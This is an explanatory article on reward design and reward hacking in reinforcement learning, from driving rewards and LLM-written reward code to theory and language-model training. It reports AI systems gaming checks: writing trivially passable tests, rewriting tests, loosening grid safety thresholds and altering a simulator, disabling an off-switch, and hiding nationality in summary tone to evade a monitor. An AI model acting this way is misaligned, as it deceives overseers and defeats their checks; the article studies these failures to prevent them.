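The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, even though the order looks sensible. Thirst returns about every ten steps, so by a rough calculation, an agent that stays at the water averages about 0.18 per step. If the food is nine steps away, an agent that goes to eat and returns when it is thirsty averages about −0.08, because it spends much of the trip hungry and thirsty. If the food were only three steps away, the same trip would average about 0.32 and be worth making.

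Nearly all participants (97%) added rewards for something other than the score, although every available algorithm could learn from the score alone. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one that defines the task and one that helps a particular algorithm learn it. The designer can then change the second without changing what counts as success.

### Eight checks for a reward function

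A designer can find some mistakes in a reward function before training an agent. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks and applies them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, examining ten in detail. Failing any of the first four checks means the reward function is flawed, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

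| Check | What to look for | Result or example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how the agent acts instead of what it achieves | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, such as a penalty for changing lanes |
| Wrong preferences | A higher return for an outcome that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 reward functions ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Wrong attitude to risk | Too many crashes accepted in exchange for successful trips | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenage driver would have |
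| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that the reward encourages | A racing car kept to the middle of the track instead of taking the fastest line |
| Missing outcomes | Something important that has no effect on the reward | Passenger comfort |
| Double counting | Two terms that measure the same outcome | Separate penalties for collisions and repair costs |
| Trial and error | Weights tuned until one algorithm performs well | All 8 papers whose authors described their design process |
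| Incomplete description | No mention of, say, the discount factor or when episodes end | 9 of 10 papers |

The check for wrong preferences needs only arithmetic. Under CARLA's reward function, a car that reaches 60 km/h and completes a 1 km route earns 1,000 for distance and 0.05 × 60 = 3 for speed, a total of 1,003. If it instead swerves fully out of its lane and crashes halfway, it earns 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501. A parked car earns 0. An agent that can't complete the route therefore does better to drive until it crashes than to stay parked.

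A reward function can rank these three outcomes correctly and still tolerate too much risk. One paper, on crossing road junctions, gave −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues estimated a return of 0.8 for a successful crossing, −1 for waiting until time runs out and −10.1 for a crash. If p is the chance of success, driving and waiting are equally good when

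0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1, so p = 9.1/10.9 ≈ 0.83.

The agent should therefore drive even if it crashes on nearly one attempt in six. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so this means a crash every 110 metres. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions favoured driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, by Knox and colleagues' estimate.

Correcting the weights can require very large values. CARLA's reward function would rank staying parked above driving with one crash every 100,000 km only if the penalty for a crash were about 100 million. With a penalty that large, an agent that crashes often early in training would learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

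The learning algorithm's settings can also undo a careful choice of weights. If the program limits rewards to between −1 and 1, a penalty of a million counts no more than a penalty of 1. With ten steps per second and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the penalty for a crash one minute away counts for only about 0.2% of its full value.

Knox advises rewarding outcomes instead of the behaviour that is supposed to produce them. The designer should choose the fewest outcomes that separate success from failure, then set their weights so that returns rank outcomes, and gambles between them, as people would. Even this can be difficult. For example, if progress is measured as the share of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though Knox and colleagues would prefer the second.

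Another suggestion is to measure every outcome in money, so that the reward function's terms need no arbitrary weights. Government agencies already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per life saved.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people have to do the eight checks by hand, which is impractical for a task as complex as driving. It calls for automatic validation and suggests starting with programs that generate dangerous traffic situations.

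### Eureka

In 2023 researchers at the chip company Nvidia and elsewhere introduced Eureka, which automated the trial-and-error routine with a language model. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, describe how it works:

1. The prompt contains a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment. From the code, the language model can tell which variables are available, such as the positions of a robot's joints.
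2. The model writes several candidate reward functions in Python. Asking for several reduces the risk that all of them contain errors.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each candidate.
4. A measure of success that a person has supplied scores the policies, and Eureka keeps the best candidate.
5. Eureka summarises the training in text, including how each term of the reward changed over time.
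6. The language model uses this summary to write a new batch of candidates, and the process repeats.

The summary helps the model work out which part of a reward function to change. Suppose a robot has to open a door, and its reward has one term for moving its hand towards the handle and another for turning the handle. If the first term rises during training but the second stays at zero, the model can add a reward for gripping the handle. The model could not tell which step was failing from a success rate of zero alone.

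Eureka's reward functions outperformed those of human experts on most of the tasks in its original tests. But its feedback consists only of numbers, so it can't distinguish between two policies that reach the same result in different ways. This is why it accepted a policy that made a humanoid robot throw a package it was supposed to push.

### Learning from videos of the robot

The Reward Design Agent, which Lee and colleagues introduced in June 2026, adds video to this process. A vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, divides the instruction into subtasks and writes reward functions with a term for each subtask. After the policies are trained, the model evaluates videos of each one, scoring every subtask from 0 to 1 and explaining the score in words. In the next round, it revises the subtasks and code of the candidate with the highest average score.

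In one round of the package task, the humanoid leaned on the box with its upper body instead of pushing with its hands. The model gave the subtask "place both hands on the rear face of the box" a score of 0.5 and wrote that the hands made only weak contact. It then changed the code to multiply the reward for moving the box forward by the smaller of the two hands' contact values. The robot therefore gets no reward for moving the box unless both hands touch it, whereas an average of the two values would still reward it for pushing with one hand.

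Lee and colleagues compared this system with Eureka on 12 tabletop tasks for robot arms and four tasks for a humanoid. Both systems used GPT-5 and the same amount of computing power. "Success" in the table is the share of attempts that achieved the goal. "Alignment" is GPT-4.1's rating, based on videos, of how well the behaviour followed the instruction. The researchers converted these ratings from a five-point scale to a number between 0 and 1.

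| Reward function | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Lee and colleagues' system improved on Eureka mainly in how the humanoid carried out its tasks, rather than in how often it succeeded. They acknowledge that Eureka had the higher success rate on some tasks. On the package task, the new system reached full success early in the search, when its alignment was only 0.30. Later revisions raised alignment to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

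In a further test on two tasks, most of the improvement came from analyzing videos. Lee and colleagues started with a version of Eureka that continued training from the previous round's best policy. Adding video analysis raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. Dividing each task into subtasks then raised success to 1.0 but alignment only to 0.84.

Rewards for one subtask can also interfere with another. In a basketball task, the rewards for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it at the basket.

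These alignment scores may favour the Reward Design Agent. It selects and revises its rewards using one OpenAI model's assessment of the videos, and another OpenAI model then grades the result. Eureka doesn't optimise for this kind of assessment. If both models fail to detect the same flaw, it won't lower the Reward Design Agent's score.

### How the methods compare

*Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review from August 2026, covers rewards that large language and vision models produce for robots and games. It leaves out rewards for training language models themselves. The review doesn't rank the methods by performance, because the studies differ too much in their tasks, algorithms and computing budgets. It does compare their costs and typical errors:

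| Method | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes reward code | Training a policy on each candidate | The code runs but rewards the wrong physical quantity, for example because the model confused two axes |
| A vision model scores images during training | Running a large model throughout training | The scene looks right but isn't, as when a hand is near a cup but not holding it |
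| A large model's judgements train a smaller reward model | Collecting judgements and training the smaller model | The smaller model gives high scores in unfamiliar situations, and the agent seeks these out |

A system called VLM-RM converts the current image and a written goal into lists of numbers and uses the similarity between the lists as the reward. MineCLIP does something similar with video clips from the game Minecraft. RL-VLM-F uses a large model's judgements to train a smaller one. The large model only has to pick which of two images is closer to the goal, which is often easier than giving each image a consistent score.

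Auto MC-Reward uses language models to write reward functions as code for agents in Minecraft. One model writes the code, a second checks its logic, and a third analyzes the agent's failures.

According to the review, the approaches are converging. Systems that write code increasingly use restricted formats, such as reward machines, which are easier to check than free-form programs. Vision systems are moving from judging whether an image resembles the goal to estimating how much of the task is complete. Dopamine-Reward, a 2026 method, uses such an estimate to shape rewards without changing which policy is best.

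According to the review, comparisons between automated and hand-written rewards often leave out the computation used in the search. In Lee and colleagues' tabletop experiments, five rounds of four candidates at 50 million steps each add up to a billion steps per task. A single training run on a hand-written reward would take a twentieth of that, not counting any trial runs needed to write the reward.

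Some newer systems test candidate reward functions more efficiently. ORSO spends less training time on candidates that do badly early on. LaRes stores the agent's past experience and recalculates its rewards under each new candidate, which works because changing the reward function doesn't change how the environment behaves.

The review also separates five kinds of evidence that a generated reward function is sound:

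- The program can read it.
- It runs without numerical errors.
- It rises when the agent makes real progress and falls when it doesn't.
- An agent that trains on it behaves as intended.
- It has a mathematical guarantee, such as the one for potential-based shaping.

None of these replaces the others. A potential-based reward can preserve the best policy for a task the designer described wrongly, and reward code that runs without errors can still reward the wrong behavior.

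### Who decides what counts as success

All of these searches need a measure for telling good policies from bad ones. In Eureka, a person writes that measure, so people may still have to do the hardest part of reward design. In another system, REvolve, people judge the agent's behaviour, and a language model uses their comments to revise the reward.

Cardenoso and Caarls built LEARN-Opt, a system that needs no human-written measure of performance. Language models read a description of the task, create their own measures and use them to choose among candidate reward functions. In the researchers' experiments, the results were as good as Eureka's or better. But the average candidate failed, so the system needed several runs to find a good one. The system also has no independent check on its understanding of the task, so if the models misread the description, they may write a reward for the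 wrong behaviour and then give that behaviour a high score.

An automated search can overfit its measure of success, much as Booth and colleagues' participants overfitted their rewards to an algorithm. Suppose 20 candidate reward functions all produce policies that succeed half the time, and the search tests each policy in ten episodes. There is a 68% chance that at least one policy succeeds in eight or more episodes. The search would then select a reward function with a measured success rate of at least 80%, although the true rate is 50%, the same as for the others.

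The review therefore recommends testing the chosen reward in environments and with random seeds that were not used in the search. It also recommends generating rewards more than once, because training ten policies on one generated reward doesn't show whether the language model would write an equally good one again.

Running new test episodes corrects for luck, but it can't fix a measure that leaves something out. For example, if the measure only records whether a package reaches its target, a robot that throws the package there will still pass every new test.

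## When an agent scores well and does the wrong thing

Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way that is bad by the true objective, as when a robot throws a package it was supposed to push. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. The bicycle that circled to collect progress bonuses was also reward hacking. The reward function is wrong in all these cases, but an agent can also learn a wrong goal from a correct reward.

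An agent trains on a reward function that is a proxy for the true objective. In many experiments, the proxy and true scores rise together at first, then the true score collapses while the proxy score keeps rising. Early success is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is safe. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Pan and others, who built flawed proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

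### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π),

where J is a policy's expected return under each reward. Switching from π to π′ would then raise the proxy score and lower the true one. Neither policy has to be optimal. Training often stops short of the optimum and its path is hard to predict, so the definition covers every switch that training might make.

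Their main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a true value and a proxy value. On either measure, the robot's score is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? | A switch that does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | no | none |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | yes | from bedroom and kitchen to attic alone: proxy 0 to 1, true 2 to 1 |
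| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | no | none |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes | from kitchen alone to attic and bedroom: proxy 1 to 2, true 3 to 2.5 |

Leaving something out is harmless here only if everything omitted matters no more than any single thing the proxy includes.

### Why random policies make hacking unavoidable

The two safe proxies in the table are safe only if the robot never acts at random. In the first row, suppose the robot switches from always cleaning just the kitchen to cleaning just the attic half the time and nothing the rest of the time. Its proxy score rises from 0 to 0.5, and its true score falls from 1 to 0.5.

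Even a proxy that ranks every action correctly can be hackable. In the earlier three-action example, let the true rewards for a, b and c be 10, 6 and 3, and let the proxy rewards be 10, 5 and 3. Compare always choosing b with choosing a 35% of the time and c otherwise:

| Policy | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always b | 5 | 6 |
| a with probability 0.35, otherwise c | 5.45 | 5.45 |

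Skalse and colleagues proved that in every environment, two reward functions are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically. Their abstract mentions only the first case.

The proof works because a policy's return is linear in its discounted visits to each state-action pair. Slightly changing a stochastic policy's action probabilities can shift these visits a little in any direction the environment permits. Each reward function has one direction in which the return rises fastest. Unless this direction is the same for the proxy and the true reward, some small shift raises one return and lowers the other. The directions are the same if, for example, the proxy is the true reward plus potential-based shaping, which changes every policy's return by the same amount.

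The theorem still applies if the designer considers only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because each set contains policies that can shift slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

If the agent in the three-action example must always choose the same action, however, proxy rewards of 10, 3 and 3 are unhackable, because they treat b and c as equal but never reverse a true preference. Skalse and colleagues proved that such a proxy exists for any finite set of policies, including the set of all deterministic ones. They did this by gradually changing the true reward until two policies tied, just before their order would have reversed.

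*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original theorem left out: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With two policies, for instance, a proxy that distinguishes them must either agree with the true ranking or reverse it. The paper also extends the theory to agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment. Such a model can reverse the ranking of two policies even if the reward function is perfect. These reversals are again unavoidable over large sets of policies, except in trivial cases, and restricting the agent to a finite set no longer guarantees a safe alternative.

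These results set a very strict standard. A hackable proxy may never lead to hacking, because the agent may not find the harmful change of policy during training. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies that have a high true return but a low proxy return. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the proxy would undervalue doing so.

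*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to practice. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the one already in use. Reward hacking occurs when the policy with the highest proxy return has a lower true return than the reference policy. By this definition, the proxy rewards of 10, 5 and 3 are harmless, because an agent that maximises them chooses action a, which is also best under the true reward.

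### A theorem about catastrophe

Most known cases of reward hacking have done little damage. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy ask when a wrong objective would lead a very capable agent to disaster. Their model has three parts:

- The designer has preferences over outcomes, represented by a true reward r* between −1 and 1. An outcome is a whole course of events, such as everything a coding agent will observe while it runs a company's software.
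- The environment determines how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome.
- The agent receives a fixed proxy r̂, learns exactly how the environment works, and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

The paper defines catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The contemporary value V₀ is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value V̄ is the best expected true reward from fully optimising a reward function chosen with no such information. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to suit that goal, so the paper takes V̄ to be close to zero and V₀ to be well above it. Performance is catastrophic if it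 falls below a threshold V† between the two.

The main theorem gives the least information about the designer's preferences that a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

The left-hand side is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, measured in bits. On the right, σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises the best uninformed reward function. D measures how far apart two probabilities are:

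D(x ‖ y) = x log₂(x/y) + (1 − x) log₂((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

The number p describes how reliably an agent can bring about a particular outcome. For each outcome, we find the highest probability with which any policy could produce it, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The largest of these averages is p.

Suppose V† = 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.001. Then D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy must contain at least 4 billion bits (about 500 megabytes) of information about the designer's preferences. If p is one in a trillion, the minimum is about 500 gigabytes.

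The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. In a simplified case, the outcomes fall at random into a billion groups, and the agent can reach only one group. It then picks the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. For the agent to do well on average, the proxy has to give a safe outcome the highest reward in a large share of the groups, and doing so takes separate information for each group.

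The paper suggests that, for a coding agent, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes. Its example is an agent that runs the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the software still passes. A designer who foresees this can forbid it, but can't list every other way the agent could go wrong.

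### The assumptions behind the theorem

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about similar ones. Real preferences aren't independent in this way, so a second theorem groups outcomes into clusters that share the same reward, and p now measures how reliably the agent can reach a cluster. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that p would still be tiny, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable.

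This argument assumes that the outcomes in a cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable. But a broad cluster may be attainable even if most of the outcomes in it aren't. For example, if the agent could nearly always switch itself off and the designer valued all the resulting outcomes equally, p would be close to 1, and the bound in the numerical example would fall from billions of bits to about 4. How much the theorem implies about real systems depends heavily on whether designers can describe safe outcomes in such broad terms.

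The theorem also assumes that whether an outcome is attainable is unrelated to whether it is good. It applies only to an agent that fully optimises a fixed reward that depends on outcomes alone, so it doesn't cover an agent rewarded for imitating human actions, or one whose designer keeps correcting the reward.

### Limiting the agent's capability

Weaker optimisation can make the same kind of proxy useful. In a further result, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law, the agent chooses a probability distribution P over policies that maximises

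λ × (expected proxy reward) − D(P ‖ P₀).

Here D measures the distance between two distributions, and P₀ is the uniform distribution over the best uninformed policies. The optimisation pressure is λ. At λ = 0, the agent picks among these policies at random, and as λ grows it concentrates on those with the highest proxy reward. By the theorem, even when proxies can contain very little information, the agent can do better than V₀ with some proxy and some positive λ. The only condition is that some of the uninformed policies may turn out better than others.

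For example, suppose there are 1,000 policies that look equally good in advance. Of these, 900 are ordinary, with a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 0.5. Another 99 are helpful, with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. The last one exploits a loophole, with a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of 0. The probability of each policy is proportional to e^(λ × proxy reward), which gives these results:

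| Optimisation pressure λ | Expected true reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 |
| 1.5 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.03 |

Developers already limit optimisation by penalising a policy for moving away from an earlier one, or by stopping training early. The theorem shows that a suitable λ exists, but a designer who can't measure the true reward can't find it directly. Limiting optimisation also keeps a capable agent from achieving all it could.

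### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer usually tests a reward function in a few environments and gets it right for those. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent treat the written reward as evidence about the true objective and take into account where the designer tested it.

In their method, the reward for a trajectory is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of squares of each type of terrain it crosses. Let w̃ be the weights that the designer wrote and w* the true ones. The agent assumes that the designer was more likely to write weights that led to good behaviour in the training environment:

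P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × w*·φ̃).

Here φ̃ is the list of average feature totals that an agent trained on w̃ would collect in the training environment, so w*·φ̃ is the true value of its behaviour there. The number β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible true objective:

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β × w*·φ̃) / Z(w*),

where Z(w*) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written.

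Suppose the training environment has dirt and grass but no lava. The lava total in φ̃ is zero whatever weights the designer writes, so the weight on lava has no effect on the likelihood. The agent remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start, even if the designer gave lava a weight of 0.

To act on this uncertainty, the agent draws a sample of possible weights and plans for the worst of them at every step. It picks the trajectory that maximises

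Σₜ min_w w·φ(sₜ),

where φ(sₜ) lists the features of the state at time t. Suppose the sample contains lava weights of −10, 0 and 10. The agent can cross two squares of lava or take a detour over eight squares of dirt, each worth −1. An agent that maximised the average reward would cross the lava, because its average weight is 0. In the worst case, crossing costs 20 and the detour costs 8, so the cautious agent takes the detour.

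Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. In the harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numerical readings that varied with the terrain. The designer's reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava much less often than robots that took the written reward literally. Both did worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on the three familiar terrains. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal robots. Inverse reward design did worse because the classifier's labels aren't a linear function of the readings, which made the true weights harder to infer.

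The method's main weakness is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer about unfamiliar things. The inference also takes a lot of computation, because calculating Z exactly requires working out how the agent would behave under every reward the designer could have written. And the method can't recover the true objective if no weighted sum of the features comes close to it.

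Later work replaces parts of this approach. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses people's preferences to correct a hand-written proxy. Under its assumptions, the best policy for the repaired reward has a true return at least as high as the reference policy's, which rules out hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the policy against a set of plausible proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward, without trying to infer the true objective.

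### Penalising side effects

A designer can correct a faulty reward only if the agent hasn't already done irreversible damage. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, therefore penalise an agent for changing what it could still achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which can be random. For each of them, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the best return it could get under Rᵢ after taking action a in state s. It then compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅:

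penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

designed reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Suppose that after doing nothing, the agent could still earn 10 under one auxiliary reward and 5 under another. If it pushes a crate into a corner and can't get it back out, these values become 4 and 5. The penalty is the total change, 6, which is divided by the sum of the original values, 15. With λ = 0.67, the agent loses 0.67 × 6/15, or about 0.27. Walking around the crate changes the two values much less, so the agent prefers that route even if it is slightly longer.

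The reasoning behind random auxiliary rewards is that many goals depend on the same things. A broken machine makes every kind of widget harder to produce, including the kind the designer turns out to want. In the experiments, five random reward functions were enough.

Turner and colleagues compared several versions in five small grid worlds. Only the full version, which could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model, passed all five tests. Relative reachability, an earlier method, penalises an agent for making states harder to reach.

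| What the agent should avoid | Designs that failed |
|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | No penalty |
| Bumping into a person | No penalty |
| Disabling its off-switch | No penalty; relative reachability; no planning model; comparison with the starting state; penalty for losses only |
| Saving a vase from a conveyor belt, then putting it back | Relative reachability; comparison with never having acted |
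| Blocking a pallet that was already moving | Comparison with the starting state |

The fourth failure comes from penalizing the agent for differences from what would have happened if it had never acted. The vase would have broken, so the penalty continues for as long as the vase is intact. The agent therefore collects its reward for the rescue and then lets the vase break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids this.

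The penalty covers gains as well as losses because of cases like the off-switch test. An agent that avoids shutdown can achieve more than one that is off, so a penalty for losses alone wouldn't discourage it from disabling the switch. Even the full penalty works only if the effects are predicted far enough ahead. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, and γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now and disabling it at the next step is worth 249, so the penalty is only 1. If the comparison is instead between disabling the switch and doing nothing until shutdown, the penalty is close to 250.

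The designer also has to choose λ. In these worlds, reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, so the agent can't earn any auxiliary reward afterward. The penalty then equals the sum it is divided by, so the designed reward is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes its task. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) instead adjust λ during use, raising it after harmful outcomes and lowering it after safe ones, to keep the long-run rate of harm below a chosen limit.

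### Optimising one step at a time

Some reward hacks take several steps, with early actions that look harmless and pay off only later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the incentive for such plans. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action if it leads to high rewards later. Under MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, training considers only the reward for the current step:

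choose a to maximise r(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

The first term is the immediate reward. The second, r_A, is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing its results. With the ideal potential described earlier, an agent that maximized only its next reward would act optimally. MONA relies on the overseer's foresight instead, so the agent learns long plans only if the overseer can see why each step makes sense.

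In the main experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had to solve programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, which another language model scored on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote a program, and its reward depended mainly on how many of its own tests the program passed. Farquhar and colleagues told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, so that training had something to improve.

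Suppose the overseer gives thorough tests and easy tests the same score, 0.9, and the program written later scores 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the easy ones. Ordinary training compares totals of 1.5 and 1.9, so it pushes the model towards easy tests. Under MONA, both kinds of test are worth 0.9, so training doesn't favour the easy ones, even though the overseer never notices that they are easy.

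Across ten runs of each method, the model with ordinary training learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better, although both methods used the same rewards.

In a second experiment, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on them using only the summaries. Nationality perfectly predicted the correct answer in this artificial data. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. MONA prevented the signalling when approval was based on a judgement of the summary itself. When the researchers instead based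 approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the signalling returned. Approval that depends on real outcomes can therefore undo the method's benefit.

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that looks up the expected answer to each test. It also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. And an agent trained this way can't easily learn a good strategy that the overseer doesn't understand, such as the Go program AlphaGo's brilliant move that experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because they thought better monitoring was enough for those systems.

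Building a good overseer is also hard. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) revisits a third environment from the original paper, in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and push in two. In the original data, the agent hacked in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training. With MONA and perfect approval, it never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with classifiers trained on examples. In the best version, the agent still never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may not have learned enough to find the hack.

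## Reward design in training language models

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make it more useful, which requires choosing a reward for the text it writes. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes writing text as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and an action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The next state is the same text with that token added, so the transitions involve no chance.

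One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give its main formula. Response i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the two get an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

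### Learned reward models

Nobody has a formula for helpfulness, so developers often learn a reward from human judgements. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each response a score r that predicts their choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If one response scores 2 points higher than another, it should therefore be preferred to the other 88% of the time. Using such scores as rewards to train a language model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

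A reward model learns to reward any feature that tended to accompany approval, including length, neat formatting, an authoritative tone and agreement with the user. Adding these features is easier than improving the substance of a response, so training exaggerates them. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace wordy and flattering responses to this cause. Some developers use AI models instead of people to compare responses, which is cheaper. But Pan and colleagues note that AI judges tend to favour their own writing and that the order of the responses can affect their judgments.

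The usual safeguard is the penalty mentioned earlier for moving away from the starting model. The language model π then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β × D(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y is the response, π_ref is the starting model and D is the same distance between distributions as before, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose two responses are equally likely at first and one scores 1 point higher. If β = 1, the best policy makes that response about 2.7 times as likely as the other. If β = 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000.

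The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text the reward model was trained to score, but it applies to good and bad changes alike. Suppose the starting model already flatters the user in 20% of its responses. Flattering every time adds a penalty of only β × ln 5, or 0.16 when β = 0.1, so it increases the net reward if it raises the average score by more than that.

Length penalties discourage unnecessary tokens, but they can also discourage useful reasoning. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each token subtracts 0.0001. Another 2,000 tokens of reasoning lower the reward by 0.2, so they are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. On a problem it will probably fail anyway, the model gets a higher expected reward by giving up quickly. Some developers instead set a maximum length and penalise responses that reach it. Gupta and Joshi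 report that this adds noise to the reward. Leaving such responses out of training helps when the limit is short, but not when it is long.

### Automatic checks of answers and code

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the model's final answer with an answer key or runs the model's code against tests. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This encourages correct results and takes few resources, but a lucky guess with invented reasoning gets the same reward as a sound solution. Many researchers had assumed this kind of reward would be hard to game.

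Programs that check maths answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. For example, a simple checker may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. In another audit, four configurations of a checker with slightly different settings accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same answers, all mathematically equivalent to the answer key. One model learned to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected correct answers in English.

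Tests of code more often accept wrong programs. For 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. A model with access to the tests may also rewrite them. Better tests help but are hard to write automatically. When language models wrote replacement tests, 61.9% of them rejected the correct patch.

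Even a computer-checked proof guarantees only that the formal statement is true, not that the statement expresses the intended problem. A benchmark where models had to infer a logical rule from examples had a similar flaw. Its checker tested only the labels that a rule predicted, and on up to 74% of the hard tasks, one model listed labels without finding a rule.

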